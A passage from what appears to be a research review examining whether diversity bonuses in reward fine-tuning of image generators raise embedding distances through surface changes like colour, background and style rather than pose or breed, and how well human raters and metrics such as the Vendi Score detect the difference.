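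These puzzles are a harsher test than any images a dog prompt would produce, because the shapes are abstract and the textures random. Eppel and colleagues got different results with renderings of recognisable three-dimensional objects. DINOv2 still found the right object 96 per cent of the time after a change of material alone, and CLIP 91 per cent. After a change of orientation alone, the figures were 88 and 79 per cent. Turning these objects therefore moved the embedding more than resurfacing them did, as a designer would want. A generator could still increase the embedding distance by changing only the material, but by less than it would by turning the object.

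Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tend to favour texture over shape, as cited in *On the dynamic evolution of CLIP texture-shape bias* (2025). In the usual test, a network classifies an image that combines the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), a conventionally trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, had a shape bias of 0.34. The same architecture reached 0.90 when its training imitated how infant vision develops. Inception is also a conventionally trained convolutional classifier, so its features probably favour texture too, though this is an inference from a related network.

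*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) reports that earlier work found a stronger preference for shape in CLIP and other vision transformers than in convolutional networks. But *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found no clear preference for shape across OpenCLIP models on the cue-conflict test, which forces a choice between shape and texture, and regards this as a failure of the test. On its own benchmark, sensitivity to shape and to texture both contributed to accuracy in OpenCLIP and DINOv2. A model that favors shape when the cues conflict can still respond strongly to texture when the shape stays the same, which is the situation a diversity bonus creates.

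### Colour

A colour histogram counts the pixels of each colour, regardless of where they are in the image. Fu and colleagues used image-similarity measures to pick which of two images was closer to a reference, then checked how often a histogram gave the same answer. If colour played no part, a measure should agree with the histogram about half the time. On 10,000 sets of random photographs, LPIPS agreed with the histogram in 65.3 per cent of cases, DreamSim in 58.4, the original DINO in 55.8 and OpenCLIP in 54.1.

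Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison on DreamSim's own data, where all three images come from one prompt. Agreement rose to 69.8 per cent for DreamSim, 67.9 for DINO and 67.6 for OpenCLIP, while LPIPS stayed at about 64. They think agreement rose because all three images show the same kind of thing, so the choices depend more on lower-level features. Images in a training group also share a prompt, so these figures are more relevant to a diversity bonus than the first set. The figures are correlations, however, and images with similar colours often resemble each other in other ways.

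DreamSim's choices followed the subject's colours (71.7 per cent) more closely than the background's (65.4 per cent). Changing a golden coat to black may therefore raise a diversity bonus more than changing a lawn to sand.

In another test, Fu and colleagues altered one property of the images at a time and counted how often DreamSim's choice changed. Mirroring the reference image had the least effect, while removing colour, shading or structure had more. The test measures how much DreamSim relies on colour, not how far recolouring an image moves its embedding. The mirroring result suggests that turning a dog to face the other way adds little to the difference DreamSim measures, even though it changes the composition.

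*Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025) applied standard alterations to images and compared their CLIP embeddings before and after. Changes of brightness and contrast, mirror flips and shifts of perspective moved the embeddings little, while random colour changes, blur and missing patches moved them more. Some surface changes therefore moved the embeddings more than flips and perspective shifts, which are mild changes of viewpoint.

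Colour changes don't move CLIP embeddings in one common direction either. *StyleComposer* (2026) rotated the hues of five scenes in 23 steps each, leaving content and layout unchanged. The directions in which the embeddings moved had a similarity of only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement, so deleting a single axis wouldn't remove colour from CLIP. This figure doesn't measure how far the embeddings moved.

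CLIP also represents some colours better than others. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP identified an object's colour correctly in 73 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the test. When the object was black, white or grey, CLIP usually gave the background colour instead.

DINOv2 features retain colour, even though the model's training included colour changes. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, trained a simple classifier on these features to predict an object's typical colour, such as yellow for a banana, and tested it on kinds of object that were not in its training data. Depending on the size of the DINOv2 model, accuracy was 71 to 81 per cent on colour photographs and 46 to 52 per cent on grey versions. Always guessing the most common colour would score 14 per cent. The drop of 25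 to 29 points indicates that the features contain visible colour, as well as some information about the usual colours of objects. Chen and colleagues averaged features over the whole image and used the best-performing layer, whereas distances between images are usually calculated from a summary in the last layer, where colour may carry less weight.

*DefaultShift* (2026) audited faster versions of image generators and found that changes in CLIP, LPIPS and DINO spread explained only 4.8, 0.8 and 4.9 per cent of the variance in how object colours had shifted. Spread is therefore a poor guide to which colours appear. The result leaves open how strongly an embedding responds to colour, because a generator can switch from mostly red cars to mostly blue ones without changing the spread of its embeddings.

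### Background

In the shape puzzles, a textured background behind a black shape was enough to make DINOv2 and CLIP miss about a fifth of the matches. When Eppel and colleagues had already changed a rendered object's material and orientation, adding a new environment also lowered accuracy, from 83 to 73 per cent for DINOv2 and from 67 to 55 per cent for CLIP.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested CLIP on backgrounds like those in the retriever example. An editing model produced 33,000 images by placing objects in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. CLIP then classified each image using ImageNet's thousand labels. Its accuracy fell by about 24 points on average, but it barely declined for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. A new setting can evidently move CLIP's embedding far enough to change the nearest label, though the size of the shift depends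 heavily on the subject. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the editing model, which can alter the object while replacing the scene.

DreamSim gives the background less weight than the subject. Fu and colleagues found that replacing the background with random noise changed DreamSim's choices less often than replacing the foreground did. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (Wickrema, Leary and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this on about 500 photographs by damaging either the foreground or the background in ten ways, including shifts of colour and saturation. Damage to the foreground lowered DreamSim's similarity score more. LPIPS scores differed little between the two and depended mainly on the size of the damaged area, as the metric's design would suggest.

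The lower weight that embeddings give to the background offers some, but limited, protection against a generator that shows the same dog against eight backdrops. The background still affects the embedding, and it often fills most of the frame. The comparison also covers only the same kind of damage to each region, whereas a generator can replace the entire setting and leave the dog unchanged.

### Blur, noise and fine texture

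Wickrema and colleagues also applied 12 kinds of damage at 20 levels of severity to 24 photographs of scenes made up mostly of buildings. DreamSim's similarity score fell gradually as blur increased, while the LPIPS score dropped steeply at the first slight blur and then stayed almost level. A generator rewarded for LPIPS distance could therefore earn much of the available bonus by blurring images so slightly that the change is barely visible. It would need heavier blur to earn the same share under DreamSim.

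DreamSim tolerates slight blur but still registers differences in texture. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared 10,000 pairs of crops from the same real texture with 10,000 pairs of a real crop and a synthetic imitation. People see the two real crops as closer, and DreamSim reproduced that ordering more consistently than LPIPS or the related measure DISTS. It can treat two patches of the same fur as similar despite their different pixels, and still register a different fur.

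### Style

A change of style redraws the same scene as a painting or a cartoon, for example. *Action Forcing* (2026), a paper on video generation, compared several methods for detecting clips that drifted into another style, using human labels on 100 clips, 20 of which had drifted. It rated each method by the chance that a drifted clip scores higher than one that has not drifted, so guessing would give 0.5. DINOv2 distance scored 0.72 and CLIP distance 0.70. Both respond to style, but 20 drifted clips are too few to rank them, and other changes between video frames may also affect the scores.

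*Substance or Style* (2023) trained classifiers to recognise alterations to an image from its embedding. The classifiers easily recognised style transfer from CLIP's embeddings, even for new styles. With embeddings from networks trained on images alone, they did worse than chance on several new styles. Those embeddings may still change with style, since a classifier can also fail if each style shifts them in an unfamiliar direction.

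Sketches are an extreme case of surface change. When Fu and colleagues used sketches to search for matching photographs, LPIPS and the original DINO tended to return photographs with white or grey backgrounds, while OpenCLIP and DreamSim more often returned the right subject. In the reverse search, DreamSim had a correct match among its first ten results 32 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for OpenCLIP, the next best. DreamSim was thus less affected by the change of medium than the others, though most of its reverse searches still failed.

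The evidence is most limited for DINOv3, the encoder in GARDO's bonus. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) measured how far edited images were from the environmental conditions they were meant to imitate. In DINOv3's embedding, edits from a conventional image-processing library were about four times as far away as edits from the best generative editor (379 against 85). In CLIP's, they were about six times as far (300 against 46.5). DINOv3 therefore registers how an edit is rendered, but these edits change colour, texture and lighting together, so the test can't isolate the effect of each.

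### Coverage of the tests

In the table, "measured" marks a response observed in one of these tests, even if the test recorded a decision rather than a distance. "Inferred" marks a conclusion drawn from a network's training or from a related network.

| Measure | Colour | Background | Texture, blur or noise | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Measured: choices often follow colour histograms | Measured: counts about as much as the foreground | Measured: jumps at slight blur | Measured: matches sketches to photographs poorly |
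| Inception features | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred: responds to texture | Inferred: responds, because a new style brings new textures |
| CLIP | Measured: responds to colour changes, little to brightness | Measured: responds, very unevenly across subjects | Measured: new textures can outweigh shape | Measured: responds |
| DINO (original) | Measured: choices follow colour when images share a prompt | Inferred: responds | Unknown | Measured: matches sketches to photographs poorly |
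| DINOv2 | Measured: features contain colour, but plain recolouring rarely outweighs shape | Measured: responds | Measured: new textures can outweigh shape | Measured: responds |
| DINOv3 | Inferred from DINOv2 | Inferred from DINOv2 | Inferred from DINOv2 | Inferred from DINOv2 |
| DreamSim | Measured: choices follow colour when images share a prompt | Measured: responds, less than to the foreground | Measured: responds gradually to blur | Measured: tolerates sketches better than LPIPS or DINO |

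## Have tuned generators been shown to vary only the surface?

No published study appears to have shown this directly, by counting breeds, poses and viewpoints with and without a diversity bonus. The developers of these bonuses report embedding distances and sample images instead. Some of their results suggest that part of the extra distance comes from surface variation, but those results could have other explanations, and one recent experiment provides evidence against this.

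### DRIFT on its own metric and on others

A generator that raises a diversity bonus by exploiting one embedding should gain more on that embedding than on held-out diversity measures, which are not used in training. Liu and colleagues rewarded DRIFT on DreamSim distance and also reported the Vendi Score, CLIP diversity and recall, using 40 images for each of 40 prompts. CLIP diversity is the average squared distance between CLIP embeddings of images for one prompt. Recall is the share of the base model's images that lie close to at least one image from the tuned model.

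The table gives DRIFT's average gains over five or six other tuning methods, including GARDO and DiverseGRPO.

| Generator and task reward | DreamSim (trained) | CLIP | Recall | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, PickScore | +36.3% | +25.4% | +17.2% | +9.2% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, HPSv2 | +26.9% | +23.3% | +8.5% | +3.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | +14.5% | +13.9% | +81.4% | +10.6% |
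| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | +11.2% | +9.8% | +18.6% | +16.8% |

On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the metric used in training increased most and the Vendi Score least, as would be expected if the model were gaming that metric. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, however, recall increased most under both task rewards, and with HPSv2 the Vendi Score also increased more than DreamSim.

Percentages on such different scales can't settle the question. Recall is often close to zero, so even a small gain can be a large percentage. In a larger test with 200 prompts and HPSv2, DRIFT's recall was 0.064, which is 15 per cent above DiverseGRPO's 0.055 but 402 per cent above the 0.013 of Nabla-GFlowNet, another tuning method. The comparison with Nabla-GFlowNet alone roughly doubled the average gain, to 137 per cent, although DRIFT covered only about 6 per cent of the base model's images.

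The Vendi Score has the opposite problem, because it rises more slowly than distance. If every pair in a set of eight pictures is 0.15 apart, as in set A of the earlier example, doubling every distance raises the mean distance by 100 per cent but the Vendi Score by only 56 per cent, from 1.90 to 2.96, even if the kind of variation stays the same. The base model in DRIFT scores 79, and a set of 40 images cannot score above 40, so DRIFT's Vendi Scores must pool images from different prompts. Part of the score therefore comes from the difference between one animal and another, which a bonus within each prompt does little to increase.

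### How much of the lost variety came back

A fairer comparison uses the share of the lost variety that each method restores:

share restored = (method − plain GRPO) / (base model − plain GRPO)

For Stable Diffusion v1.5 with PickScore, the published results give the following shares. GRPO-KL is plain GRPO with a KL penalty and no bonus.

| Method | DreamSim | CLIP | Recall | Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
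| GRPO-KL | 10% | 0% | 12% | 16% |
| GARDO | 21% | 10% | 9% | 12% |
| DiverseGRPO | 19% | 9% | 9% | 11% |
| DRIFT | 52% | 20% | 12% | 19% |

The DRIFT row in the main results appears to show the effect of the bonus alone, without DRIFT's other two components. Its gains over plain GRPO are the same, to two decimal places, as those a separate ablation lists for the bonus by itself.

The bonus recovered about half of the loss on DreamSim and a fifth or less on the other measures. The KL penalty without a bonus recovered as much recall as DRIFT and nearly as much of the Vendi Score. DRIFT's pictures for a prompt are thus much further apart in DreamSim than GRPO-KL's, but they cover hardly more of the base model's range. Putting the same dog against different backgrounds could produce this result.

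This pattern could have other causes. Training on a metric tends to raise that metric most, whatever kind of variation the generator adds. Recall is measured against the base model's pictures, so a KL penalty, which pulls the generator towards the base model, tends to raise it. New poses that the base model rarely makes would add little recall. The recall shares are also too low, because the base model scores 1.0 only by comparison with itself. CADS, a sampling technique that adds noise to the prompt without tuning, produces pictures even further apart than the base model's, and its recall is 0.66. With 0.66 as the ceiling, DRIFT's share would be 21 per cent, in line with its shares on CLIP and the Vendi Score.

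GARDO's bonus uses DINOv3 rather than DreamSim, but GARDO also restored about twice as much diversity on DreamSim as on the other measures. Some of DRIFT's larger gain on DreamSim therefore probably comes from the metric itself rather than from training on it. However, CLIP diversity is a weak held-out metric for DRIFT, because DRIFT trained on DreamSim, which uses CLIP as one of its encoders.

Calculated this way, the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium look less like a counterexample. With PickScore, DRIFT restored 34 per cent of the loss on DreamSim, 23 per cent on CLIP, 11 per cent on recall and 21 per cent on the Vendi Score. But with HPSv2, it restored slightly more of the loss on CLIP (24 per cent) than on DreamSim (23 per cent), and recall barely changed.

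The ablation is the best argument against reading the gap between the DreamSim and Vendi gains as gaming. Besides the diversity bonus, DRIFT adds noise to the prompt during training and filters the candidates, and neither step rewards the generator for distance. Prompt noise alone raised DreamSim diversity by 8.5 per cent and the Vendi Score by 2.9 per cent. The filter alone raised them by 24.2 and 7.8 per cent, and the bonus alone by 49.8 and 21.7 per cent. The Vendi gain was about a third of the DreamSim gain without the bonus and more than two-fifths with it. If the gap came from gaming, the Vendi gain should have been a smaller share of the DreamSim gain with the bonus.

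### Rankings that reverse with more prompts

The trained metric and a held-out metric sometimes rank methods differently on diversity. On Stable Diffusion v1.5 with HPSv2, DRIFT scored higher than DiverseGRPO on DreamSim (0.574 against 0.489) but lower on the Vendi Score (45.9 against 48.7). On 100 prompts, DRIFT scored higher on both DreamSim (0.643 against 0.536) and the Vendi Score (65.6 against 62.2).

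A comparison of DiverseGRPO with plain GRPO, which has no bonus, looks more suspicious but is too fragile to count as a case of gaming. On 40 prompts, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv2, DiverseGRPO raised DreamSim diversity from 0.387 to 0.407 while the Vendi Score fell from 33.8 to 31.5. Gaming would produce this pattern, since DreamSim was the trained metric and the Vendi Score was held out. But on 200 prompts the Vendi Score rose as well, from 31.7 to 33.7. The standard deviations of the Vendi Scores on the 40 prompts were only 0.3 and 0.4, so the choice of prompts evidently matters more than they suggest.

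Liu and colleagues base their claim of structural variation on sample images. One figure compares ten selected pictures for the prompt "Rat" from each version of the method, and they see more variation in appearance, pose and background as they add components. The pictures may well show structural variation, but ten selected samples cannot show how much of the average increase in distance came from pose and how much from background.

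### A similar bonus tested on a different encoder

In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that a distance bonus can raise diversity by measures other than the one it rewards. They rewarded distance in DreamSim's DINO branch and measured diversity in its OpenCLIP branch. They show algebraically that DRIFT uses the same form of reward, apart from a constant factor, a cap and a separate normalisation.

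They added this bonus to RAM, a method that trains a generator on its own images, weighted by advantage, and keeps it close to the base model. Diversity usually falls as the task score rises, so a model that had learned less could look more diverse. To avoid this, they took the first checkpoint in each run to reach a fixed task score. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

| Task score reached | Base model | RAM | RAM with bonus | Gain |
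|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval 0.96 | 0.302 | 0.174 | 0.225 | +29% |
| Text rendering 0.96 | 0.258 | 0.192 | 0.224 | +17% |

The figures are average distances in the OpenCLIP branch. Where several strengths of RAM's penalty reached the target, the table shows the most diverse result. The bonus restored 40 and 48 per cent of the variety that RAM had lost, about twice the share that DRIFT restored on CLIP. On DrawBench, a set of general prompts outside the training tasks, the gains were 13 and 12 per cent.

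A generator that had only exploited a quirk of the DINO branch should not gain this much in OpenCLIP, so the result is good evidence against gaming that depends on one encoder. It is much weaker evidence against surface variation, because both encoders can register the same surface change, such as a new colour. Both branches were also fine-tuned to match human judgments of similarity, so they are closely related.

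Passaro and colleagues also measured drift, the Fréchet distance between a tuned model's images and the base model's images for the same prompt. If the bonus had mainly brought back the base model's poses and viewpoints, drift should have fallen. It fell slightly at the GenEval target, from 120 to 114, but stayed at about 136 in the text-rendering runs, even though the images in those runs were 17 per cent further apart from one another. The text-rendering result might reflect surface variation, new structural variation, or an overall shift in style that hides a partial return of the base model's poses and viewpoints.

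Two other versions of the method penalise distance from the base model's images as well as closeness to siblings. In the text-rendering runs they cut drift to between 121 and 125. One of them measures distance in the generator's own latents, which mostly carry low-level features, and uses no image encoder in training. At the GenEval target it still raised OpenCLIP diversity, a perceptual metric, from 0.174 to 0.196. Either the generator made some structural changes, or the metric also rises with low-level ones.

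### GARDO and DiverseGRPO measured by their own embeddings

He et al. compared GARDO with and without its diversity bonus while keeping the KL scheme the same, which isolates the effect of the bonus well. On GenEval, the bonus raised the diversity score from 20.0 to 25.0, above the base model's 21.8, with no loss of task score. In the text-rendering runs, the diversity score rose from 19.9 to 21.6. Broken images are unlikely to explain the gain, since several preference scores not used in training also rose. But the diversity score is an average distance between DINOv3 embeddings, which the bonus also uses. It would rise whether the generator found new compositions or put the old ones in front of more backdrops.

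DiverseGRPO's reward and evaluation also overlap, because Liu, Huang and colleagues use DreamSim distance both to set the bonus and as their main measure of diversity. They compare DiverseGRPO with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for flow models, which they ran without a KL penalty.

| Generator and task reward | DreamSim distance | FID to base model (lower is closer) | SSIM to base model (higher is closer) |
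|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.128 → 0.152 (+18.8%) | 56.2 → 43.1 | 0.170 → 0.214 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 0.138 → 0.158 (+13.9%) | 68.7 → 62.5 | 0.158 → 0.182 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv3 | 0.163 → 0.185 (+13.9%) | 34.0 → 29.8 | 0.197 → 0.210 |

DiverseGRPO lists FID and SSIM as diversity metrics, but both measure how closely the tuned model's images resemble the base model's. SSIM does this by comparing local brightness, contrast and pixel patterns. Both scores improve if the generator stays close to the base model, which is what the paper's constraint on the first denoising steps is meant to ensure. The scores therefore can't separate the effect of the diversity bonus from that of the constraint. They also can't distinguish variation in poses from variation in backdrops, because the base model varies both.

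In an ablation, the constraint alone raised DreamSim diversity, and adding the bonus raised it further. Increasing the bonus's weight raised diversity again, although late in training a weight of 5 gave little more than a weight of 3. All of these gains were measured with DreamSim, the metric that the bonus rewards.

The sample images are more informative. At step 720 of one run, the model produced an elephant in side view, which it rarely did by then. The cluster bonus gave the image extra reward, and the model went on producing such views later in training. Viewpoint is structural, so in at least one case the bonus seems to have preserved the kind of variation a designer would want. For the prompt "A photo of a beautiful young woman, cute", Flow-GRPO produced nearly identical expressions and viewpoints. Liu, Huang and colleagues describe DiverseGRPO's alternatives as "diverse stylistic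 interpretations", which suggests that at least some of their variety was in style. The two examples show that structural and stylistic variation can both occur under the same bonus, but they don't establish how common each is.

### Lighting and background in RefMix

The clearest published description of a large diversity gain that came partly from surface changes is in *RefMix* (Kim, Simon and colleagues, 2026), whose method has no diversity bonus. For 18 of the 24 images in each training group, the untuned base model performs roughly the first tenth of the denoising steps and the tuned model does the rest. This brings back kinds of picture that the tuned model has stopped making, while the task reward stays the same. The base model also performs the first steps when RefMix generates images for evaluation.

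One study applied RefMix to three tuning methods, NFT, AWM and RAM, and measured the average DINOv3 and LPIPS distances between 16 images for each of 64 prompts.

| Task | Method | Task reward | DINOv3 distance | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | NFT | 22.56 → 22.54 | 0.084 → 0.099 | 0.390 → 0.429 |
| PickScore | AWM | 22.56 → 22.61 | 0.083 → 0.087 | 0.566 → 0.570 |
| PickScore | RAM | 22.77 → 22.77 | 0.077 → 0.086 | 0.592 → 0.603 |
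| GenEval | NFT | 0.781 → 0.811 | 0.084 → 0.087 | 0.381 → 0.460 |
| GenEval | AWM | 0.815 → 0.799 | 0.049 → 0.132 | 0.340 → 0.618 |
| GenEval | RAM | 0.822 → 0.837 | 0.059 → 0.101 | 0.503 → 0.596 |
| Text rendering | NFT | 0.933 → 0.934 | 0.102 → 0.114 | 0.271 → 0.267 |
| Text rendering | AWM | 0.932 → 0.933 | 0.157 → 0.167 | 0.548 → 0.484 |
| Text rendering | RAM | 0.833 → 0.890 | 0.089 → 0.115 | 0.622 → 0.640 |

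The largest gain was for AWM on GenEval, where the DINOv3 distance rose 2.7-fold. Kim and colleagues say much of the variation in the AWM sample images is in lighting and background. They also describe changes in viewpoint and object appearance across the samples as a whole.

Nobody rewarded AWM for distance, so this isn't a case of gaming. But it suggests that a generator's DINOv3 distance can rise steeply when much of the visible change is superficial. GARDO's bonus uses DINOv3 as its encoder, and previously that encoder's response to lighting and background could only be inferred from its predecessor. The evidence consists of a remark about a handful of samples and an average over 64 prompts, so we can't estimate from it how much of the rise came from surface changes.

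In the text-rendering results for NFT and AWM, DINOv3 distance rose while LPIPS distance fell, although the reward included no diversity metric. Two diversity measures can therefore move in opposite directions without any gaming, so a gap between a trained metric and a held-out one, as in DRIFT, is weak evidence of gaming on its own.

Much of RefMix's variety depends on the base model performing the first denoising steps. In a separate comparison with NFT, Kim and colleagues let the tuned model perform every step at evaluation. RefMix then had a lower DINOv3 distance than ordinary NFT on all three tasks, for example 0.076 against 0.100 on GenEval. When the base model again performed some of the steps, RefMix's images were 12 to 44 per cent more varied than ordinary NFT's at the same task reward. The AWM samples also fit the earlier suggestion that the first denoising steps determine brightness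 and backdrop as well as layout.

### What a collapsed group leaves to reward

RefMix's starting point suggests why a diversity bonus might end up rewarding surface changes even if its embedding responds well to pose. A bonus can only reinforce differences that appear in the group. If a kind of picture has probability p, the chance that at least one example appears among N independent images is

1 − (1 − p)^N

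If one dog in a hundred is a greyhound, a group of eight images has about an 8 per cent chance of containing one, and a group of 24 has about a 21 per cent chance. A 95 per cent chance would take about 300 images. Nearly every group probably contains small differences in light and background. A bonus that starts after the generator has collapsed could therefore reinforce surface changes at almost every update, but a greyhound at only a few. This is an inference from the formula, not an observed result, and it would matter less for a bonus that is active from the start of tuning, when greyhounds are still common.

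Kim and colleagues also trained NFT on GenEval with an explicit diversity bonus, which was larger for images less similar to the rest of their group in DINOv3 features. They normalised the bonus separately from the task reward, as DRIFT does, and added it to the advantage with a weight of 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2. Variation rose and the task reward fell. In DRIFT's experiments with PickScore, the bonus had raised both, so whether it lowers the task reward seems to depend on the task, the tuning method or the weight. Kim and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish a general limit on diversity bonuses. They measured variation by distance in DINOv3 features, which the bonus also used, and did not count how much of the added variation came from new viewpoints or new backgrounds.

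## Can people tell surface variety from deeper variety?

People can usually judge one kind of variety and ignore another if they are told which to judge. When they are asked only which set of images is more diverse, their answers don't show whether a generator has varied its subjects or just the backdrops. The best evidence for this comes from Albuquerque and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, who tested raters on images with planned differences. Their study did not include a generator trained on a diversity bonus, so applying its results to gaming is an inference.

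### A test with known answers

Albuquerque and colleagues built what they call a golden set from ten pairs, each made up of a concept and an aspect in which it can vary. For flowers, the aspect is colour. The researchers chose eight kinds of flower and eight colours, and had Google's Imagen 3 generate three sets of eight images:

- the rose set: eight roses, each in a different colour
- the red set: eight kinds of flower, all red
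- the mixed set: eight kinds of flower, each in a different colour

The other nine pairs follow the same pattern. They include animals and backgrounds, chairs and materials, clothes and patterns, and buildings and architectural styles.

Raters saw two sets side by side and chose one of four answers: the left set is more diverse, the right set is more diverse, they are equally diverse, or unable to answer. Since colour is the aspect of interest, raters should judge the rose and mixed sets equally diverse, and each more diverse than the red set. (The paper says that the red and mixed sets should be rated equally diverse, but this contradicts its previous sentence and is presumably a slip.) A rater who picked at random would be right 25 per cent of the time, or 33 per cent if they never chose "unable to answer".

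When the question did not name an aspect, raters gave the expected answer 30.0 per cent of the time for sets of four images and 26.7 per cent for sets of eight. Albuquerque and colleagues describe this as chance level. When the question named one, accuracy rose to 82.5 per cent for sets of four and 53.3 per cent for sets of eight.

The raters may have seen the differences and still scored low because they gave sensible answers to a different question from the one the researchers had in mind. Someone who counts every difference would call the mixed set more diverse than the red set, as the answer key does. But they would also call the mixed set more diverse than the rose set, where the key expects a tie, and they would have no clear reason to choose between the rose set and the red set. If the three comparisons came up equally often, a careful rater with this broad idea of diversity might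 match the key only a third of the time, or slightly more.

The same ambiguity could hide a gamed bonus. Suppose a rater compares the eight retriever pictures with eight from a run without the bonus, in which the same retriever always sits on the same lawn. The rater would correctly say that the set with eight backdrops is more diverse. A researcher could then report that people had confirmed the gain in diversity, although neither set contains a second breed or pose. If asked how many breeds each set contains, the rater would answer one for both.

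### Counting, and the chairs that looked alike

Naming the aspect helped much less with eight images than with four, so Albuquerque and colleagues added a counting step. Before comparing two sets, raters counted how many different values of the aspect they saw in each, such as how many different backgrounds. Accuracy for sets of eight rose from 53.3 to 77.9 per cent. The raters' final choices correlated closely with their counts (0.88), so they seem to have relied on the counts.

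Eight images is a small set for this field. DRIFT's evaluation, for example, uses 40 per prompt. If people struggle to compare eight at a glance, their overall impression of 40 is unlikely to be reliable.

Some of the remaining errors probably came from the answer key, which was based on the prompts rather than the pictures. One set was supposed to show chairs in a range of materials, but every rater counted only three or four kinds. The researchers looked more closely and found that the chairs did look alike, even though the prompts had named different materials, such as metal, iron and aluminium. The raters' count is the better standard for judging a diversity bonus, since a difference that nobody can see is no use to someone choosing between pictures.

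The golden set mostly tests the reverse of the skill needed to detect gaming. In most of its pairs, the named aspect is on the surface, such as colour, material, pattern or background, and raters have to ignore changes in the kind of object. For animals, they had to count the backdrops and ignore the animals. Catching a generator that games its bonus would require the reverse, which may well be easier because most people can name kinds of animal, but the golden set doesn't test it. None of its ten aspects is pose or viewpoint either.

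### Five generators compared

Albuquerque and colleagues then used the version with the counting step to compare five generators: Imagen 3, Imagen 2.5, Muse 2.2, DALL-E 3 and Flux 1.1. The prompts covered 86 pairs of a concept and an attribute, including some structural ones, such as the species of a tree. Each generator made 20 images per prompt, which the researchers shuffled into sets of eight. Including the pilot runs, 20 annotators made 24,591 judgments. Each comparison took 32 seconds on average.

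The annotators agreed well. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was above 0.8 for every pair of generators. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 ranked as the most diverse.

High agreement shows that people applied the instructions consistently, which the counting step makes easier, but not that their answers were right, because these images had no answer key. The paper also reports agreement for each pair of generators rather than for each attribute, so its figures wouldn't reveal whether people judged species less reliably than colour.

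The concepts are simple, everyday objects such as apples, bridges and laptops, and the researchers deliberately excluded people. Viewers often notice collapse in faces, and judging whether two portraits show the same person may be harder than counting the colours of apples. Each comparison also covers only one attribute, so a full check of the dog portraits would need separate questions about breed, pose and viewpoint.

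### How well the Vendi Score matches the raters

Albuquerque and colleagues also used the annotations to check the Vendi Score against human judgment. They took the pairs of sets that raters had not called equally diverse and checked whether the set with the higher Vendi Score was the one raters had chosen. The score matched the raters' choice about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and the choice of embedding made no significant difference.

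The Vendi Score did better when the raters saw a large gap between the two sets. In about a quarter of the data, the raters' counts for the two sets differed by more than four, for example seven colours against two. For these pairs, the score picked the right set about 80 per cent of the time, and embeddings from networks that process only images worked best.

The Vendi Score was a poor guide to when raters would call two image sets equally diverse. Albuquerque and colleagues tested whether the two sets' scores were closer together in those cases. On a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1, the result was below 0.6 with every embedding they tested. A modest rise in a Vendi Score is therefore weak evidence that people would see more variety in any particular attribute.

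Inception features did well on images from the five generators but poorly on the golden set. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that a generator with low diversity usually produces near-duplicates, which Inception detects. They say Inception is less effective when other aspects interfere, for instance when "the background is changing while the animal is staying the same", which is close to the retriever example.

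The remark doesn't specify whether Inception overrates or underrates the diversity of such a set. In the golden set, the named aspect for animals is background, so one animal in front of eight backdrops counts as diverse. If Inception failed there, it would be underrating the variety in backdrops, which is plausible for a network trained to name the animal. A designer who wanted different breeds would welcome that, because changing the backdrop would do little to raise the score. But the published accuracy combines all ten pairs, so this is a possible explanation, not a measured result.

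Naming the attribute helped people but not the embeddings. Albuquerque and colleagues used PaLI, which processes an image and a question together, to produce embeddings that should depend on the question. Asking about the relevant attribute gave no consistent advantage over asking an unrelated question, where the Eiffel Tower is, apparently because the embeddings depended almost entirely on the image. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose AI model, was more accurate than the human raters on the golden set when given written instructions to count the values of the attribute and ignore everything else. Software can therefore follow such an instruction, at least when it counts values instead of measuring distances.

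### People want different kinds of variety

Naming an aspect also changes how people compare individual images. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* collected about a million judgments on some 24,000 groups of three images. Raters picked the odd one out with respect to a named aspect, such as lighting or pose. Two randomly chosen raters agreed 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent by chance. DreamSim, whose output doesn't depend on the named aspect, matched a rater's choice 50.5 per cent of the time, and LPIPS 46.2 per cent.

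Part of that gap probably comes from ordinary errors in the metrics. The researchers also designed the images to differ in several ways at once, which makes a single answer less likely to fit every aspect. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about bonuses based on DreamSim distance, such as DRIFT's, because DreamSim measures an overall impression of similarity, and people stop relying on that impression when asked about a specific aspect.

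People's requests are just as mixed when they can choose what should vary. *T-DIG* describes a system in which users type what they want to vary, and a language model writes several prompts for an unchanged image generator. For a dog playing in a park, one user asked for different breeds. For people at a table with laptops, one user wanted to vary the laptops and the camera angle, another wanted the people to be doing different things, and a third wanted to vary their ethnicity. Some users wanted surface variety, such as a change of art style for a family standing in the rain. If a study doesn't name the aspect to judge, two raters looking at the same images may judge different aspects.

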